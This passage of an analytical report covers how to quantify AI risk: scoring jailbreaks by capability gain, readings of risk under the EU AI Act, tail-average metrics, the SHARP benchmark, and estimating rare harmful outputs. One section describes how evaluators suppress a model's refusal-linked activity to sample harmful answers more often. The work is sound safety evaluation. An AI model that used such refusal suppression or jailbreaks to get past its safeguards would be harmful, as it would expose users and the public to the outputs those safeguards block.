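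A plain total would need such limits because high scores on other components can make up for a zero on capability gain, the component that matters most. A jailbreak with no capability gain and the maximum on the other three components would total 9 out of 12, while one with the maximum capability gain and 1 on each of the others would total 6. The first would rank as more serious, although it gives its user nothing of value.

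To see how limits help, suppose a developer divides the total by 4 to get a rating from 0 to 3, then keeps the rating within 1 point of the capability gain. These numbers are only an illustration.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Other three, total | Total ÷ 4 | Allowed range | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain, maximum elsewhere | 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Maximum gain, low elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
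| Moderate throughout | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 |

The ceiling lowers the first jailbreak's score and the floor raises the second's, which puts them in the right order. The third score is unaffected.

The ceiling, unlike the floor, corrects a weakness of adding ratings. If each step on a component stands for a multiple, as in the assistant example, adding ratings amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. The result should then be zero if any quantity is zero, but a rating of 0 only means the lowest step. CVSS 3.1 avoids this problem by giving a flaw with no impact a score of 0, however easy it is to exploit, and adding impact and ease of exploitation only for other flaws. By that standard, the ceiling in the table is too high, since a jailbreak with no capability gain still gets a 1.

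The floor is a value judgement. It keeps a jailbreak with a large capability gain near the top of the list even if the other components suggest that it will do little damage in practice. A developer who trusted the other scores and ranked jailbreaks by expected loss would have no reason to add a floor. But developers may well be wrong about how hard a jailbreak is to use or how far it will spread, and these errors do the most harm when the capability gain is large. A floor is a crude but reasonable protection against them.

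The limits also make small differences in one rating more important. In the illustration, a jailbreak with the maximum on the other three components rates 1 if reviewers score its capability gain as 0, and 2 if they score it as 1. The total rises by only a quarter of a point, from 2.25 to 2.5, and the rest of the increase comes from the ceiling. Developers would therefore need to define each level of capability gain clearly, and should check whether reviewers who work separately give the same score.

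A jailbreak's rating is only part of a risk score. If two jailbreaks have the same rating but people use one 10,000 times and the other once, the first will do far more harm, and a developer can learn how often each is used only from records of use. Likelihood also matters for deciding what a model should refuse. Researchers proposed a metric called Expected Harm, which multiplies severity by the likelihood of execution, and found that models tend to refuse requests linked to unlikely harms more firmly than those linked to likelier ones.

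## The EU AI Act: what "combination" of probability and severity can mean

Developers can choose their own rules for rating jailbreaks, but the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a legal definition of risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The Act doesn't specify how to combine them.

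The harms in question are mainly to health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy. Article 5 bans some uses of AI. Other systems count as "high-risk", either because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices or because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields like hiring, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements that don't apply to most other systems.

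Providers must assess risk when they claim that a system covered by Annex III is not high-risk, and the Commission must do so before adding a use to that list. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no official method for calculating risk.

### Two systems under three rules

Gasiola and colleagues describe several ways to read "combination". Under expected risk, a system is high-risk if its expected loss exceeds a threshold. Under a severity-first rule, the regulator assesses severity first and estimates probability only for systems that could do enough harm. Under a probability-first rule, the regulator assesses probability before severity.

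Suppose a staff-rostering tool has a 0.5 probability per year of causing a harm of severity 1, and a water-pump controller has a 0.00001 probability per year of causing a harm of severity 10,000. Their expected losses are 0.5 and 0.1 per year. The thresholds below are invented to show how the rules differ.

| Rule for "high-risk" | Roster tool | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at least 0.3 | High-risk | Missed |
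| Expected loss of at least 0.05 | High-risk | High-risk |
| Severity of at least 100, then probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000 | Missed | High-risk |
| Probability of at least 1 in 100, then severity of at least 1 | High-risk | Missed |

An expected-loss rule can flag both systems if its threshold is low enough. The other two rules can do so only if their first cutoff is so low that it excludes almost nothing. One would have to lower its severity gate from 100 to 1, and the other its probability cutoff from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

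The order of the two steps, which Gasiola and colleagues stress is important, changes the result only if the cutoffs change with it. If a regulator requires the same minimum severity and minimum probability in either order, the same systems will qualify. The last two rows differ because each has a strict first cutoff and a lenient second one. A severity gate also doesn't help if the second step is the ordinary expected-loss test. For example, a gate of 100 followed by an expected loss of at least 0.3 would miss both systems.

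Severity-first rules have a practical advantage because small probabilities are hard to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that the pump controller's yearly probability of failure is at most 0.00001, its provider would need about 300,000 controller-years without such a failure. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. If the true probability were three times the estimate, the controller would reach the expected-loss threshold of 0.3. It would stay high-risk under the severity-first rule even if the true probability were a tenth of the estimate.

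A severity gate also works with an ordinal severity scale, since people only have to agree on which harms are above the threshold. Expected loss requires a number for every harm, and a loss of free expression has no obvious price. Gasiola and colleagues note that an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad, but the Commission's own impact assessment concluded that it could not calculate a monetary value for effects on fundamental rights.

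### Balancing harm against purpose

Gasiola and colleagues' fourth reading brings in benefits and costs. A regulator considers the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost companies and public authorities. It then picks the lightest treatment that makes the balance acceptable.

They give no formula, but a simple version would add the remaining expected loss to the cost of regulation, subtract the benefits, and accept any result of zero or less. Suppose a system has an expected loss of 10 if unregulated and 4 if its provider meets the high-risk requirements, which cost 1. With benefits of 8, the result is 10 − 8 = 2 without regulation and 4 + 1 − 8 = −3 with it, so the system should be classified as high-risk. With benefits of only 4, the result is 6 without regulation and 1 with it, so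 the regulator should ban the system.

Some of the Act's provisions fit this pattern. For example, it bans AI that infers emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion on workers may be the same. However, balancing is less convincing as a reading of "combination". Article 3(2) mentions neither benefits nor the cost of regulation, and a regulator can't calculate the two expected risks to be balanced without first deciding how to combine probability and severity. Lawmakers might use balancing to decide what to do about a risk, but that is a separate question from how large the risk is.

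### The choice of event

Any probability also needs a defined event. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 40% chance of rain. If the forecast means that rain falls on 40% of similar days, the day may well stay dry. If it means that rain will fall during 40% of the day, some rain is almost certain.

Suppose each interaction with an AI system has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a harm with severity 100. Its 10,000 users each interact with it 1,000 times a year, for a total of 10 million interactions a year.

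| Event | Probability | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|
| A particular interaction causes harm | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| A particular user comes to harm during the year | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| At least one user comes to harm during the year | 0.99995 | 100 |

With the threshold of 0.3, the system is high-risk only if the assessor chooses the last event. Even that product understates the expected loss, because it is the same for a year with ten cases as for a year with one. The expected number of cases is ten, so the expected loss is 10 × 100 = 1,000 a year. An assessor can use any of these events to compare similar systems, but the threshold has to refer to the event chosen, and only the expected number of cases gives the total harm.

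Severity-first rules have the same difficulty. Gasiola and colleagues point out that each post on a social media site may affect a user's mental health only slightly, while the accumulated effect could be serious. The harm won't meet any sensible severity threshold if the event is defined as one post, but it might if the event is defined as a year of use.

The Act gives some guidance on this for additions to Annex III. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how widely people are likely to use a system and how much harm the system has done or could do. This requirement is hard to reconcile with counting only the chance of harm in one interaction.

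### Does the Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act treats some effects on fundamental rights as unacceptable regardless of how probable they are, even though a very severe but very improbable harm can have a low expected loss. Their main example is Article 5(1)(h), which bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with some exceptions. They say the ban is based only on the severity of the effect on people's rights.

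Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 5(2) requires police to weigh "seriousness, probability and scale" when they rely on an exception to the ban on live biometric identification, such as a search for a kidnapped child. They must weigh these for both the harm that would follow if they didn't use the system and the consequences for people's rights if they did. The ban itself doesn't mention probability, but a live system scans everybody who walks past the camera, so some intrusion on privacy is nearly certain. A lawmaker who cared only about expected loss could therefore have written the same ban.

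Two other bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, apply only if the system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to. Gasiola and colleagues interpret this as a check on severity followed by a check on probability. But the text requires both conditions in no stated order, so it would support checking probability first equally well.

The Commission's 2026 review gives them better support, because neither of its conditions for considering an extension of Article 5 mentions probability. The conditions are that a practice outside the current bans undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and that other EU laws leave a gap.

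For high-risk systems, Gasiola and colleagues argue that lawmakers listed uses that could do severe harm in Annex III and then, in Article 6(3), let providers exempt a system if harm is improbable. However, the exemption in the European Commission's *Article 6* covers systems that pose no significant risk, without requiring a probability. Its specific conditions describe the system's task, such as a narrow procedural job or preparation for someone else's assessment. Limiting a system to sorting documents for a judge probably makes a wrongful judgment less likely, but it may also make any error less serious. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

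The Commission also considered both probability and severity when it reviewed which uses to add to Annex III. It decided against adding most AI tools for independent learning, partly because it had found no incidents involving them. It left out cameras that detect traffic offences mainly on grounds of severity, because the consequences for drivers are less intrusive than those of a criminal case. To find evidence of harm, its staff went through 3,791 incidents reported, mostly by the media, between January 2024 and May 2025, and excluded those that were only hypothetical. This method works well for finding common harms, but a failure with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 would almost never appear in such a sample.

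Gasiola and colleagues also argue from principle that if fundamental rights set moral limits on what companies and governments may do, violating the core of a right is wrong whatever the benefits. This is a good reason for bans. But although they put severity first, they accept that a very low probability could still move a system from banned to high-risk.

The case for expected loss begins with the Act's definition of risk, which includes probability and severity without ranking them. Recital 52, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also refers to both when describing high-risk systems. Parliament had proposed defining a "significant" risk by a combination of its severity, intensity, probability and duration, in text reproduced by Digital Policy Alert. The final Act omits that definition, so it is only weak evidence of what lawmakers intended.

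Expected loss also fits the principle that regulatory burdens should be proportionate to risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting requirements to the severity and uncertainty of risks, drawing partly on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on cost-benefit analysis. A strict severity threshold can impose heavy duties on a system because of an extremely unlikely failure, and none on a system that does minor harm to millions of people.

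Gasiola and colleagues find that expected loss can miss rare, severe harms. A high enough severity value would fix this, but only if someone can defend both that value and the probability, which is often impossible for rare harms. The articles therefore support a severity gate as an explanation for many of the bans, but not as the general meaning of "combination". For high-risk systems, expected loss is at least as natural a reading, and the Commission could add a gate for severe harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

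### Risk hacking

Because the Act leaves much of this to the companies it regulates, Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the interpretation that makes its system look safest. For example, the provider could report the risk per interaction instead of per year, or collect little data and treat any harm it hasn't observed as having a probability of zero.

Suppose a provider checks 1,000 interactions and finds no harm. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Over 10 million interactions, that allows for anywhere from zero to about 30,000 cases. If the provider checks 100,000 interactions and still finds nothing, the upper limit drops to about 300 cases.

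A regulator could therefore require providers to use the upper limit. Collecting less data would then make a system look more dangerous, so providers would have a reason to test more. Small companies might find the testing expensive. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would at least make a convenient choice easier to spot.

Since the conditions in Article 6(3) concern tasks, a provider may find it easier to manipulate the description of its system than the probability of harm. It might describe a hiring tool that ranks applicants as one that merely "prepares" a manager's decision, even if the manager rarely looks past the first five names. This won't work if the tool profiles applicants. Otherwise, the provider must document its assessment and register the system, but authorities see the assessment only if they ask for it. The European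 Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), released for comment in May, include practical examples, which should leave less room for such descriptions.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

After a serious incident, probability mostly stops mattering. A provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its high-risk system caused it, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider (or, in some cases, the organisation using the system) learns of the incident.

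| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious injury or damage to property | 15 days |

The deadlines generally get shorter as incidents get worse, but the deadline for a death is five times as long as the one for a disrupted power grid, perhaps because a grid failure can endanger many more people while authorities wait. A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests across several member states. A breach can therefore qualify because it affects many people, even if the harm to each is small. Near misses don't count as serious incidents, because the definition requires actual harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law, so authorities will need other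 sources of information about precursors.

Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI have delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 73 has no start date of its own, but it covers only high-risk systems, so its deadlines will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

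The original bans have applied since February 2025. The amendments add bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator. Companies may not market a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Even for these harms, then, the ban depends partly on how readily they could occur.

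## Language models with the same average harm and different worst cases

A company choosing between language models usually compares their average scores on a fixed set of test prompts. A model that often does slight harm can have the same average as one that does severe harm but only rarely. Two ways to treat them differently are a severity gate, like those behind some of the EU's bans, and a tail average, which is the mean loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

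### Averaging the worst 5%

The tail average comes from finance, where it builds on an older measure called value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) define value at risk as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with a given probability, such as 95%. The tail average, which they call conditional value-at-risk, is the mean loss in the remaining 5% of cases:

tail average = (sum of probability × loss over the worst share q of cases) ÷ q

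Here q is the size of the tail, such as 0.05. When the edge of the tail cuts through a group of equal losses, only the part of the group inside the tail counts. A follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers this case, which is common when analysts work from a list of scenarios.

Suppose three systems each lose 10 per period on average. System A loses 10 every period, B loses 1,000 once in 100 periods, and C loses 100,000 once in 10,000 periods.

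| System | Mean | Value at risk, 95% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% | Worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

For B, the worst 5 periods in 100 have one loss of 1,000 and no others, so the average loss over those periods is 200. For C, the worst 500 periods in 10,000 have one loss of 100,000 and no others, so the average is also 200. Value at risk is zero for both, so by that measure the two dangerous systems look safer than A.

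Many papers use a shorter definition of the tail average, the mean of all losses at or above the value at risk. This definition fails for B and C because their value at risk is zero and every loss is at least zero, so it averages all the losses and gives the ordinary mean of 10.

The 5% tail average separates A from B but not B from C because both B and C do harm in fewer than 5% of periods. Once a harm is rarer than the tail, all of it falls inside the tail, and

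tail average = probability × severity ÷ q = mean ÷ q

If losses are never negative, the average loss over the worst 5% of periods can't exceed 20 times the mean. Any system that does harm in less than 5% of periods reaches that limit exactly, so if its mean loss is 10, its tail average is 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, whatever the combination of probability and severity.

The right-hand columns show that a smaller tail separates B from C. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, suggest setting limits on several tails of different sizes at once. Smaller tails need more data, since the worst 0.01% of 10,000 periods is a single period.

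The choice of period matters as much as the size of the tail. The two assistants from the start have the same expected loss over a million conversations a month, although only one of them ever fails severely. Both do harm in fewer than 5% of conversations, so their tail averages per conversation are identical, at 0.4. The monthly tail average is about 20,300 for the assistant that never fails severely and about 44,700 for the other, because its worst months contain three or more severe failures.

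### Why banks moved away from value at risk

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties for a measure of risk. If one activity loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk should be at least as high. Doubling every loss should double the risk, and adding a fixed loss to every case should raise the risk by that amount. The risk of two activities together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. A measure with all four properties is "coherent". The tail average is coherent, but value at risk is not, because it lacks the fourth property.

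Suppose a company runs two services that fail independently, each losing 1,000 on 4% of days. The 95% value at risk of each is zero. But at least one of them fails on 7.8% of days, so the value at risk of the pair is 1,000. If the company instead runs two copies of one service, which always fail together, it loses 2,000 on 4% of days and its value at risk is zero.

| Arrangement | Value at risk, 95% | Worst 5% |
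|---|---|---|
| One service | 0 | 800 |
| Two independent services | 1,000 | 1,032 |
| Two copies that fail together | 0 | 1,600 |

*Coherent Measures of Risk*, the abstract of a talk by Heath, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, warns that value at risk can discourage diversification. In the table, a manager with a limit on value at risk would choose the two copies, even though their worst case is larger. Heath adds that value at risk doesn't let a firm divide a risk limit among its activities. Here, each service could meet a limit of zero while the pair exceeded it.

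In 2016, the Basel Committee, which sets international capital standards for banks, decided to replace value at risk with the tail average in its rules for trading losses. It did so mainly because value at risk doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the cutoff, so banks could hold too little capital against extreme losses. The committee also moved the cutoff from 99% to 97.5%. For normally distributed losses, the old and new measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The new measure is higher mainly for portfolios with more extreme losses than a normal distribution would produce.

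### Combining the mean with the tail

A tail average alone can miss frequent minor harms. Suppose system D loses 1,000 in 5% of periods and nothing in the others. One faulty update adds a loss of 10 to each of the other periods. Another update instead raises the severe loss from 1,000 to 1,190. Each update adds 9.5 to the mean. The last column is 0.9 times the mean plus 0.1 times the tail average.

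| System D | Mean | Worst 5% | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update | 50 | 1,000 | 145 |
| Extra minor losses | 59.5 | 1,000 | 153.6 |
| Larger severe losses | 59.5 | 1,190 | 172.6 |

The mean is the same after either update, and the tail average doesn't change when the extra losses are minor. The mix rises after both updates, but about three times as much when the extra losses are severe. Each unit of expected loss counts 0.9 outside the worst 5% of periods and 0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2.9 within them. An operator can therefore choose the weights in the mix by deciding how much more a unit of loss matters in a bad period than in an ordinary one.

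The mix still gives B and C the same score, 29, whereas power weighting would score C higher. An operator worried about losses like C's needs a smaller tail or a severity gate in addition to the mix.

The alternative to mixing the mean and the tail average is to reject any system whose tail average exceeds a limit, then pick the system with the lowest mean from the rest. Krokhmal and colleagues describe the investor's version, which maximises expected return subject to a limit on the tail average. This approach avoids choosing a weight, but once a system is just under the limit, reducing its tail average further doesn't improve its ranking.

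### A simulation with chosen pay-offs

In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes this kind of limit for AI systems that act on their own. A system may use a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, only if the policy's tail average and its probability of breaking a set constraint are both low enough. Duffey illustrates the idea by simulating two policies 200,000 times each.

Each run has 20 steps and starts in normal conditions. At every step, conditions have a 2% chance of turning adverse, and they then stay adverse. In normal conditions, the aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step and the conservative one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per step in adverse conditions, and the aggressive policy loses a further 10 once, when conditions turn. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

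| Policy | Mean total | Runs that break the constraint | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.75 | 7.8% | 47.4 |
| Conservative | 8.87 | 2.0% | 37.6 |

The rewards and penalty are enough to reproduce these results closely without a simulation. A run has about 16.3 normal steps on average, so the aggressive policy's extra 0.2 per step adds about 3.26. Conditions turn adverse in 33% of runs, so the penalty subtracts about 3.32 on average. These amounts nearly cancel, so the two policies have almost equal means. In the worst 5% of runs, however, conditions turn adverse within the first three steps. The aggressive policy has then gained almost no extra reward but still receives the full penalty, so its average loss in those runs is nearly 10 higher.

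The example shows clearly that two policies can have similar means and different tails, but it gives no evidence of how often real AI systems differ in this way. It also doesn't show the two measures disagreeing, because the conservative policy is slightly better on the mean too. Duffey rejects the aggressive policy without giving numerical limits. A limit of 5% on broken constraints would rule it out, for example, but a limit of 10% would not. He also describes an agent for which the tail limit reverses the choice between acting alone and asking a human, but gives no figures for it.

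### SHARP: eleven models and 901 prompts

In *SHARP* (January 2026), Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson applied a tail average to eleven language models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025. They gave each model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models then judged each answer without being told which model had written it.

The judges' ratings produce four scores from 0 to 1, for bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and unreliable information. SHARP converts each score h to −ln(1 − h) and adds the four results. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.9 becomes 2.3 and 0.99 becomes 4.6, so an increase near the top of the scale adds much more to the total than an equal increase near the bottom. The main measure is the average of this total over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows roughly how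 much of a model's total measured harm comes from those prompts.

| Model | Mean | Worst 5% | Share of harm in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 22% |
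| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

The rankings by mean and by tail are almost identical. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places, and the 95% intervals for their tail averages overlap (3.30 to 4.25 and 3.15 to 3.83).

This is much weaker than the paper's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. No two models in the table do. The paper also presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as an example of a decision that depends on the measure, but they rank seventh and eighth on both measures. For someone who wanted only a ranking of these models on these prompts, the mean would have worked almost as well.

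The tail average is more useful for finding what to fix. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured harm comes from about one prompt in twenty, so its developer could read those answers in an afternoon. Abhishek and colleagues also break down each tail average by type of harm. Bias accounts for 44% of Llama 3.3 70B's tail average, while unreliable information is the largest part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, at 33%.

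Other choices in the method affect the ranking at least as much as the switch from mean to tail. Combining the four scores with a root-mean-square average instead of logarithms moves Qwen3 from fifth to third in the tail ranking. Leaving out either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge reverses the order of three of the 55 pairs of models, and both judges were also among the models tested. Abhishek and colleagues say that only the order of their scores is meaningful. But a mean and a tail average both depend on the distances between scores, so SHARP has the same weakness as averages of 1-to-5 severity ratings.

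Adding the four scores may also count one fault several times. A racist answer will probably score badly for bias, fairness and ethics, and the average correlation between the scores ranges from 0.64 to 0.89 across models. The correlations are much lower within the worst 5% of prompts, which Abhishek and colleagues take as support for adding the scores. That inference is doubtful because selecting prompts with a high total tends to lower the correlation between the scores. A prompt can get into the group with one very high score or with several moderate ones.

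Low scores don't necessarily mean that a model is useful and safe, since a refusal can score well. The study also collected only one answer to each prompt, so its tail consists of the prompts whose single answers were worst. A model that answers a prompt dangerously once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly look harmless on that prompt.

### Measuring outputs that almost never occur

A test with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, like the 3 in 1,000 for the AI provider that found no harm in 1,000 interactions. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

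(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, and the tester must be able to recognise a failure.

System C shows why the upper limit is a better guide than the observed average. In a test of 1,000 periods, C has a 90% chance of losing nothing, so it will usually look safer than A, which loses 10 every period. At the upper limit, C's expected loss would be 0.003 × 100,000 = 300 per period. That is 30 times the true value, but it shows the operator that the test was too short for a harm this severe.

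Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. The tester makes the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested it on small models that always give their most probable output, searching for prompts that lead to a rare output. It worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both methods worked better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion.

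A deployed model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer or a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but rose to only 64%, so repeated sampling can reveal differences between models that look equally safe when each request is answered once.

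To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model. They compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern linked to refusing, and partly suppress it. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and calculate

estimated probability = average of (1 if the answer is harmful, 0 if not) × (its probability in the original model ÷ its probability in the unsafe version)

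Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the unsafe version gives one in 5, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times more likely in the unsafe version. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 answers are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. The estimate is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, 95% of tests would produce no harmful answers.

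In practice the ratio varies from answer to answer, and a few answers with large ratios can dominate the estimate, so the unsafe version must stay close to the original. Angell and colleagues blend the two models' word probabilities and can switch back to the original model partway through an answer. They use a tenth of the requests to choose settings that keep the estimates stable.

They report that the method matches plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weaker for harms this rare than for more common ones, because their reference was plain sampling with 10,000 answers per request. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that finds one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. They left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison. The method also gives estimates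 as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too low to confirm by plain sampling.

The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the judge, a language model that Angell and colleagues used to identify harmful answers. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers, 10,000 samples will produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests, even if the model is perfectly safe. Some of the rise from 1.6% to 74% could come from such errors. Measuring a rate of 1 in a million requires either a judge with a false alarm rate much lower than that or people to check the answers it flags.

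We may learn little about a model's general behaviour from even an exact estimate for one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For one rewrite of that request, it was 28%. If users chose equally among the original and its 25 rewrites, that rewrite alone would raise the average probability to at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original.

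Testers can use estimates from many prompts to predict the highest harm probability among new ones. If a share F of the tested prompts has a harm probability below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99% and 100 new prompts, that chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues tested this by using 30% of the rewrites to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so both groups could contain versions of the same request. Predicting the answers to entirely new requests would be harder.

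The method needs access to a model's internal workings, so outside testers can't apply it to a closed model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions and on models that don't reason at length before answering, though they explain how to extend it to longer conversations and reasoning models. They used small sets of requests likely to cause trouble. The operator of a deployed assistant would still need to know how often real users ask each kind of question before turning these estimates into an expected loss.

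## AI systems in operation: which weights raise the alarm soonest

Tests before release can put an upper limit on how often a model fails. Once an assistant is in use, its operator also needs to notice when the failure rate rises, for example after a faulty update. The expected-loss score works badly for detecting such a rise in the assistant with about 10,000 minor errors and 1 severe failure a month.

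The severity-weighted total averages 20,000 a month. As with fatal crashes, its variance depends on the squares of the weights, so severe failures contribute 100,000,000 to the variance and minor errors only 10,000. The standard deviation is therefore about 10,000. If minor errors double, the total rises by 10,000, or one standard deviation. The count of minor errors has a standard deviation of only 100, so the same change raises that count by 100 standard deviations.

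Suppose the operator investigates whenever the weighted total for a month exceeds 45,000.

| What has happened | Chance of an alarm each month | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false alarm) | 1.9% | 53 months |
| Minor errors have doubled | 8.0% | 12 months |
| Severe failures have doubled | 14% | 7 months |
| Both have doubled | 32% | 3 months |

Without a separate limit on minor errors, an operator would take a year on average to notice that they had doubled. With a limit of 10,400 on the monthly count, the operator would notice about 16 days into the first month and would get a false alarm less than once in a thousand years. A doubling of severe failures is hard to detect with or without a separate count. Even if the operator counts them separately and investigates any month with four or more, detection takes seven months on average.

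### Deriving the detection weights

If events are independent, an event's detection weight, its value as evidence of a raised risk, follows from the Poisson formula. This gives the probability of seeing n events when the expected number is λ:

probability of n events = e^(−λ) × λⁿ ÷ n!

Let λ₀ be the expected number at the old rate and λ₁ the expected number at the new one. Dividing the probability of the observed count at the new rate by its probability at the old rate shows how strongly the count favours a change. The factorials cancel, and taking the natural logarithm gives

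evidence = n × ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

When several kinds of harm are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add. The operator therefore adds ln(new rate ÷ old rate) for each event and subtracts a fixed amount for each period, regardless of severity.

The weights do depend on what the operator thinks a fault would do.

| Suspected change | Weight of a minor error | Weight of a severe failure |
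|---|---|---|
| Both rates double | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Only minor errors double | 0.69 | 0 |
| Minor errors rise by 10%, severe failures tenfold | 0.095 | 2.3 |
| Minor errors fall by 20%, severe failures double | −0.22 | 0.69 |

If every rate doubles, each event counts equally, and the best score is the number of events. In the third row, a severe failure counts 24 times as much as a minor error, still far less than 10,000 times. The last row might describe an update that makes the assistant more careful with facts but easier to manipulate. A fall in minor errors is then a warning sign, though it would look like an improvement on the severity-weighted total.

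The severities of 1 and 10,000 could also serve as detection weights, but only for a very unusual fault, such as one that doubles severe failures while raising minor errors by just 0.007%, or less than one extra error a month.

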